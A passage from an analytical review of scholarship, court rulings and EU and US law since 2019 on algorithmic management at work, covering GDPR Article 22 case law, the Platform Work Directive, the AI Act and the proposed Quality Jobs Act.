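Atkinson and Collins (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights at Work*, cite the article among early works that concentrated on privacy and equality. This fairly describes its material on data but leaves out its argument about accountability. Atkinson and Collins argue that algorithmic management threatens many other rights, including freedom of association, freedom of expression and due process. One of their examples is Whole Foods, the American grocery chain, which reportedly used a "heatmap" to predict which of its stores might unionise, based on factors including wages, racial diversity and the distance to local unions. The blueprint uses the same case to argue that a ban should cover anonymous data, because the GDPR protects only personal data and an employer could close a "risky" store without identifying anybody.

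Other works on the same subject did not necessarily draw on the article. De Stefano's *'Negotiating the Algorithm'* (2018) had already shifted attention from the number of jobs to their quality, and discussed people analytics, a year before the journal accepted Adams-Prassl's article. The two papers appeared in the same issue. De Stefano later wrote the book *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022) with Antonio Aloisi. In *Introduction — Your Boss Is an Algorithm*, Aloisi and De Stefano say that digital tools are more likely to replace managerial roles and intensify work than to cause mass job losses. This is very close to Adams-Prassl's forecast, but De Stefano may well have reached it independently.

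### Disagreements about the law

Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023) challenges the idea that employment law needs a "fundamental rethink", at least on discrimination. She found existing European law "remarkably robust". Most of its gaps predate the software, and she thought careful judges could resolve the issues that look new. She advised lawmakers to reinforce equality law rather than reform it.

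Adams-Prassl now accepts much of this. The blueprint he wrote with Kelly-Lyth treats bias as a problem that existing law can often handle. In the 2026 brief, he still objects that discrimination law works only after the harm has happened and that claimants struggle to prove their case. A woman rejected by software sees only her own rejection, and she would need data about many applicants to see a pattern. This is a good argument for giving such data to worker representatives.

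Zoe Adams and Johanna Wenckebach, in *Collective regulation of algorithmic management* (2023), argued for giving workers more collective power than the blueprint would. They favoured co-determination, under which an employer needs the agreement of workers' representatives, as German employers do on some matters. Consultation is much weaker, because an employer can hear workers' objections and still install the system. Under the blueprint, consultation is the minimum, and co-determination would extend to algorithmic management only in countries that already have it.

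Adams-Prassl has moved towards their position. In *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*, he, Ferreras and colleagues want lawmakers to extend and deepen collective bargaining, works councils and co-determination to cover all aspects of technological change. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, likewise want bargaining over whether and how employers introduce a system. They report an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains. The result supports consultation, but the sample is small and the experiment did not test whether a veto would do better. Atkinson and Collins also point out a practical limit to a veto. If the software comes from an outside supplier, an agreement to change how it works achieves nothing unless the supplier cooperates.

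Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, made a more fundamental criticism. In her *Yale Law Journal* essay *Data Laws at Work* (2025), she argued that EU data laws treat workers like consumers. A consumer who dislikes how a company uses her data can, at least in theory, go elsewhere, but a worker is legally under her employer's direction and needs the wage. Dubal therefore thinks rights to information and consent miss what workers most need, which is secure jobs, predictable pay and dignity.

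She adds that software often ranks workers against one another, so knowing the rule may not help them. Suppose an employer disciplines the slowest 25 of its 100 workers. If it tells everyone the rule and they all work 10 per cent faster, they will be working harder but 25 of them will still be disciplined.

Dubal tested her argument on litigation by eleven drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. With help from a union and a non-profit, the drivers won access on appeal in 2023 to information about how the companies allocated work, set pay and flagged drivers for fraud. Ola listed factors it used to allocate work, such as cancellation history and a "fraud probability score", but did not give their weights, and the rules had changed by then. Uber had still not provided adequate information when Dubal wrote, and paid penalties instead. She found that the victories had done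 little to stop arbitrary dismissals or unpredictable pay.

The Ola case supports Dubal's argument better than the Uber case does. Uber's drivers never received the information the court had ordered, so their experience is evidence of weak enforcement more than of the information being useless. A company that would rather pay penalties than disclose information probably thinks the information is worth something. Dubal herself reports that data requests helped some drivers get their jobs back, and that evidence of tight control may help drivers prove they are employees.

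Dubal was criticising EU legislation, and she cites Adams-Prassl's 2018 book on the gig economy rather than the article or the blueprint. Part of her criticism does not apply to the blueprint, which rejects consent as a legal ground and bans automated dismissal. (The EU's Platform Work Directive also requires a human to make dismissal decisions, which Dubal overlooks when she says that it does not prohibit automating them.) But five of the blueprint's eight options rely on information, consultation, review or assessment, and she would expect little from those alone. The two differ most on pay. Dubal wants a complete ban on wage-setting by software. The blueprint has no such ban, although its limits on legal grounds might restrict the practice.

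In *Algorithmic Management*, Zoe Adams (2024) doubts that law can do the job any of these proposals gives it. Writing as a Marxist, she cites both the 2019 article and the blueprint as part of a literature that takes the "desirability and capacity of law" for granted. In her view, employers invest in management technology partly to limit workers' resistance, and the law helps them do so. She therefore judges algorithmic management by its effect on workers' ability to organise. Software that schedules people at short notice, isolates them and gives each a different incentive makes it harder for them to find a common grievance.

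She also says that this literature treats algorithmic management as inevitable, which is unfair to Adams-Prassl, whose 2020 essay rejects technological determinism. Her point about law is harder to answer because it depends on what the law is for. Adams-Prassl wants decent work within the present economic system, while she wants to replace that system. She still discusses ways to use the law as part of a wider political strategy.

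### What surveys and field studies found

The 2019 article could not show how common algorithmic management was, but later surveys provide some evidence. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Algorithmic management tools were already common in most of these countries. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but they also complained that accountability was unclear and that the tools' logic was hard to follow. These complaints, from the people who are supposed to be in control, give some support to the control/accountability paradox.

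According to Aloisi and De Stefano, a Flash Eurobarometer survey of October 2026 found that 42 per cent of small and mid-sized EU firms used AI or algorithmic management. Because the figure combines the two, it may include firms that use AI only to write advertisements. In the same survey, 36 per cent named performance monitoring among their current uses. If that is a share of the firms with such tools, only about 15 per cent of all the firms surveyed monitor performance this way.

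Surveys of employers and managers have limits that a larger sample would not remove. A manager can report that the firm has a scheduling program but may not know how often anyone overrules it. Managers who chose a product have a reason to think it works, and they are unreliable sources on how it affects the people below them.

Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, in which algorithmic performance monitoring was associated with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This does not prove that monitoring causes the harm, because employers may be more likely to monitor jobs that were already stressful, such as those in call centres and warehouses. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same workers before and after monitoring begins, ideally alongside similar workers who are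 not monitored.

Fieldwork gives a better view of what happens after the software produces a number. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, observing their online communities and interviewing 16 workers. The tracking system's record often differed from the work people had done, and somebody had to resolve the discrepancy. Workers also used what they called "tricks" to cope with the system or resist it. Cheon and Erickson compare these to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy had earlier seen in a factory, where workers found satisfaction in beating their quotas and so also served the company's aims.

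Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and people who post about their job online may be unusually unhappy with it. But the study is good evidence that a vendor's description of total control shouldn't be taken at face value. It is also consistent with Amazon's guidelines for managers on Staten Island. Software has greatly changed the manager's job in these warehouses but has not eliminated it.

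### Did management change before jobs went?

Adams-Prassl forecast that AI would change managers' routines before it took workers' jobs. By late 2026, American figures broadly supported him. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a workforce of over 160 million. Meanwhile, management software had become common in most of the countries that the OECD surveyed.

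The layoff count is rough because it depends on what companies say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may not disclose that AI played a part. The count also misses people who were never hired, which matters because hiring had stalled by November. A low unemployment rate can also hide losses in particular occupations if other work is growing. For example, Goldman estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

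The second half of the forecast, that software would eventually replace human control of the workplace, remains unproven. None of these surveys measures how many managers have lost their jobs to software, and the warehouse study found that managers still worked there.

Goldman's analysis also suggests that the order Adams-Prassl predicted may reassure workers only temporarily. Goldman sees AI hurting employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. Call centres were among the first workplaces to adopt heavy algorithmic monitoring, so customer service may be an occupation where software first changed the boss's job and then replaced workers too.

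## What courts and lawmakers have decided since 2019

When Adams-Prassl published his article, the GDPR had applied for little more than a year, and he could report only how scholars interpreted its rules on automated decisions. Courts have since answered most of the questions he left open. However, the two leading judgments come from disputes about credit, and the most detailed new employment rules protect only people who work through platforms.

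### When has software made the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023) makes it much harder for an employer to avoid the article by having a manager sign whatever the software produces. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

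In the 2026 policy brief, Adams-Prassl takes the case to mean that a decision can still count as automated when a human is involved but draws strongly on the software's output. That is a fair reading, though the Court unexpectedly treated the company's production of the score as the automated decision, rather than the lender's refusal.

Article 22 is not limited to credit, so the ruling should also cover a recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain score. It is less clear how the ruling applies when an employer runs the software itself and the manager knows the worker. A court would probably ask how often managers depart from the software's output, and why. In SCHUFA's case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. By that standard, the Baltimore dismissals, as Amazon's lawyer described them, look more automated than those on Staten Island.

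The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed dismissal in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by Uber and Ola drivers. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the staff's part was more than symbolic. The ruling puts the burden of proof on the company, which helps workers because they have no means of knowing what happened inside it.

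A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber told drivers too little about these automated decisions. CNIL, the French regulator that first received the complaint, gives a "complete absence of human intervention" as the reason for the fine in *Automated decisions* (2026).

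Uber has appealed, so the finding is not final. Its spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said company policy includes human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Both sides could be right about different periods, since the case concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022 and the authority accepts that the violations have stopped. The outcome should show whether Article 22 can deter a large company. The remedy has been slow for the 171 French drivers who complained in 2020, and an administrative fine does not compensate them for lost earnings.

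### What must a company explain?

The Court of Justice settled the dispute over a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested that she might not pay. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

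That is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. On the main question, the Court sided with the broader reading of the GDPR. It also addressed Adams-Prassl's concern that explanations could conflict with coworkers' privacy. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

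An employee can use this ruling as a phone customer can, but only if the decision about her counts as automated. She cannot rely on the ruling if her manager gave the score little weight. An explanation of an individual decision also will not reveal bias, as Wachter's group conceded.

### What may countries add for employees?

Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries make "more specific" rules for employment. Adams-Prassl found this wording odd, and one fear was that a country might use it to weaken protection. *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* (C-34/21, 2023) arose when schools in the German state of Hesse livestreamed lessons during the pandemic without asking for teachers' consent. The state relied on its own law, which allowed the processing of employees' data where necessary for employment. The Court held that a rule under Article 88 must go beyond repeating the GDPR, with content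 specific to employment and safeguards for employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights. Courts must disregard a rule that fails this test, unless it has another valid basis in the GDPR.

*K GmbH* (C-65/23, 2024) concerned a German employer that had moved staff data into software from the American supplier Workday under an agreement with its works council. The Court ruled that such agreements must also comply with the GDPR's general principles and that judges may review them in full. The "more specific" rules that Article 88 allows therefore cannot weaken the GDPR's protection. But Article 88 still only permits countries to make such rules, so an employee gains nothing from it where neither her government nor her union has made any.

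### Control and discrimination

Courts have readily recognised control by software. In 2020, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers, a British category with rights to a minimum wage and paid leave. Its reasons included Uber's use of ratings to manage drivers and its practice of logging out those who declined too many trips, which Adams-Prassl had also described. Both courts used existing legal tests, which suggests that this part of employment law needed less rethinking than he expected.

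Discrimination law has also worked in at least one case. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a Bologna court's 2020 ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo's system gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. The rule was simple enough for the court to see whom it would hurt. A claimant would find it harder to prove discrimination by a model that combines hundreds of weak correlations.

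### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, contains the EU's first detailed rules on algorithmic management. They resemble several options in the Oxford blueprint.

Before selection begins, the platform must tell an applicant about the automated systems it will use to assess her. It must not process data on her emotional state or private conversations, or collect data when she is neither working nor offering to work. It must not try to predict whether she will join a union, or infer her health, migration status or political opinions. The directive's preamble adds that platforms should not rely on her consent to process her data.

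By her first working day, the platform must give the worker a plain description of the systems that affect her, including the main factors they use, how much each one matters, and the grounds on which it may close her account. If the software later flags her, "a human being" must take any decision to suspend her or end her contract. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and she can discuss them with a contact person. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give her a reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

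The platform must also evaluate, at least every two years, how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. The staff who do this must have the authority to override those decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The platform must consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes one. If it has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay for an expert to advise the representatives. Regulators can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest limit.

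The directive avoids two weaknesses of Article 22. Its duties to inform and explain cover systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform cannot escape them by adding a manager to the process. It also has no equivalent, for dismissals, of the GDPR's exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Its data rules mostly also cover self-employed people, but those who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation do not get the right to an explanation and review.

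The directive does not say what the human being who dismisses someone has to do. The people who oversee the system must have competence, training and authority, but the sentence on dismissal sets no such requirement. A platform could assign one person to approve hundreds of deactivations a day. Courts could rule that such approvals don't count as human decisions, as the Amsterdam court effectively did, but a worker would probably have to sue to get a ruling.

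If facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also partly answers Adams-Prassl's question about jurisdiction, because it covers work done in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters.

### A deadline most countries missed

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three of the 27 countries that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. They relied on a commercial tracker for Italy and Slovakia, so the count may need correcting. About half of the others were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively",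 according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

The delay hurts workers because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. If a platform closes a Berlin driver's account before then, she can still use the GDPR, and German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But she cannot sue the platform directly for breaking the directive's rule on human decisions. The Court of Justice can fine governments for being late, as it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

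### Why ordinary employees are left out

The directive would almost certainly not help a warehouse employee such as the one in Baltimore, even in Italy, because it covers only platform work. The European Union explains in the preamble that platforms use algorithmic management as their standard way of organising work, and that the resulting problems, including false self-employment, are "particularly acute" in platform work. It also acknowledges that such systems increasingly replace managers' functions in businesses generally, and that problems such as unpredictable hours and unclear status are "broader than platform work".

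These are good reasons for regulating platforms first, but they do not show that other workers need less protection. False self-employment is a particular problem on platforms, but an unexplained dismissal is just as bad for someone with an employment contract. Countries may go further when they implement the directive. Germany did not plan to, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), although it was considering whether to ban platforms from using subcontractors.

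### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers conventional employment. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. The supplier must manage risks, use suitable training data, document and test the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and inform workers before using it. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape notes that the Act puts fewer obligations on employers than on suppliers.

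These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions already applies, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

The Act also has a gap, which the Baltimore case illustrates. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A program that counts warnings and prints a termination notice at the sixth is probably not AI under this definition, even though it can lead to someone losing their job just as a neural network can.

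### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission wants to extend protection to other workers through a Quality Jobs Act. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five subjects, along with health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The aims are to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The consultation of unions and employers closed on 28 September.

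The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) wants binding legislation. Its submission cites a Eurobarometer survey in which 62 per cent of respondents knew that their employer used digital technology to manage them, but only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation. It also cites Adams-Prassl's 2019 article as evidence that algorithmic management is a major challenge for labour law. This citation shows that the article has reached the people lobbying for a law, but not that it has influenced the law's content.

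BusinessEurope, which represents employers, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness, according to Pape. In December 2025, the European Parliament agreed with the unions that legislation was needed and called for a directive on algorithmic management. Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Finnish unions' Brussels office, fears that the political climate will weaken the new rules, as reported in Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

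The Commission had not yet proposed the act on 30 November 2026, when Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that its vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would adopt the proposal in early December. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for putting it into national law, which most countries have just missed. At the same pace, ordinary employees would get similar rights at the end of 2031.

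### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. The 2026 policy brief cites California's AB-1651 as law, but the bill failed in the state legislature in 2022. It would have banned employers from relying solely on monitoring data to dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later bill on automated dismissal, SB 7, in 2025. California regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that discrimination law applies to automated hiring and management, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Review of automated dismissals seems necessary. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

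### Employer, supplier or neither?

The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. At work this is normally the employer, even if it rents the software. After *SCHUFA*, a supplier that scores people on its own account may be responsible too. This might include a company that searches criminal records and sells reports on job applicants. Adams-Prassl notes that such reports often confuse one person with another and hardly anyone checks them before they reach the employer.

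The Platform Work Directive makes the platform responsible. If a courier's contract is with an intermediary, such as a fleet company, EU countries must give her the same protection as a courier who contracts directly with the platform, where appropriate by letting her claim the full amount she is owed from either company. This addresses the old practice of using intermediaries to avoid an employer's duties, but the directive gives her no claim against whoever wrote the software.

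The AI Act puts the heavier duties on the supplier, but it leaves enforcement to regulators and gives workers no right to damages. A new Product Liability Directive will let people claim compensation from software makers for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A worker made ill by defective monitoring software might have a claim against its maker, but one who has only lost her job would not. American law may go further. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue the software supplier as an agent of the employers that used its software. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

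A dismissed employee can still sue her employer under ordinary dismissal law, no matter who wrote the program. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to say so expressly and to hold suppliers accountable for flawed systems. A job applicant is the most likely to find nobody liable. Suppose a supplier's software ranks her 40th out of 200, and a recruiter glances at her application but interviews only the top ten. The employer can say that a person made the decision, and the supplier that the recruiter did not draw strongly on its ranking. If a court believes them both, Article 22 does not apply. She could still claim discrimination, but EU law gives her no general right to find out how the software ranked the other 199.
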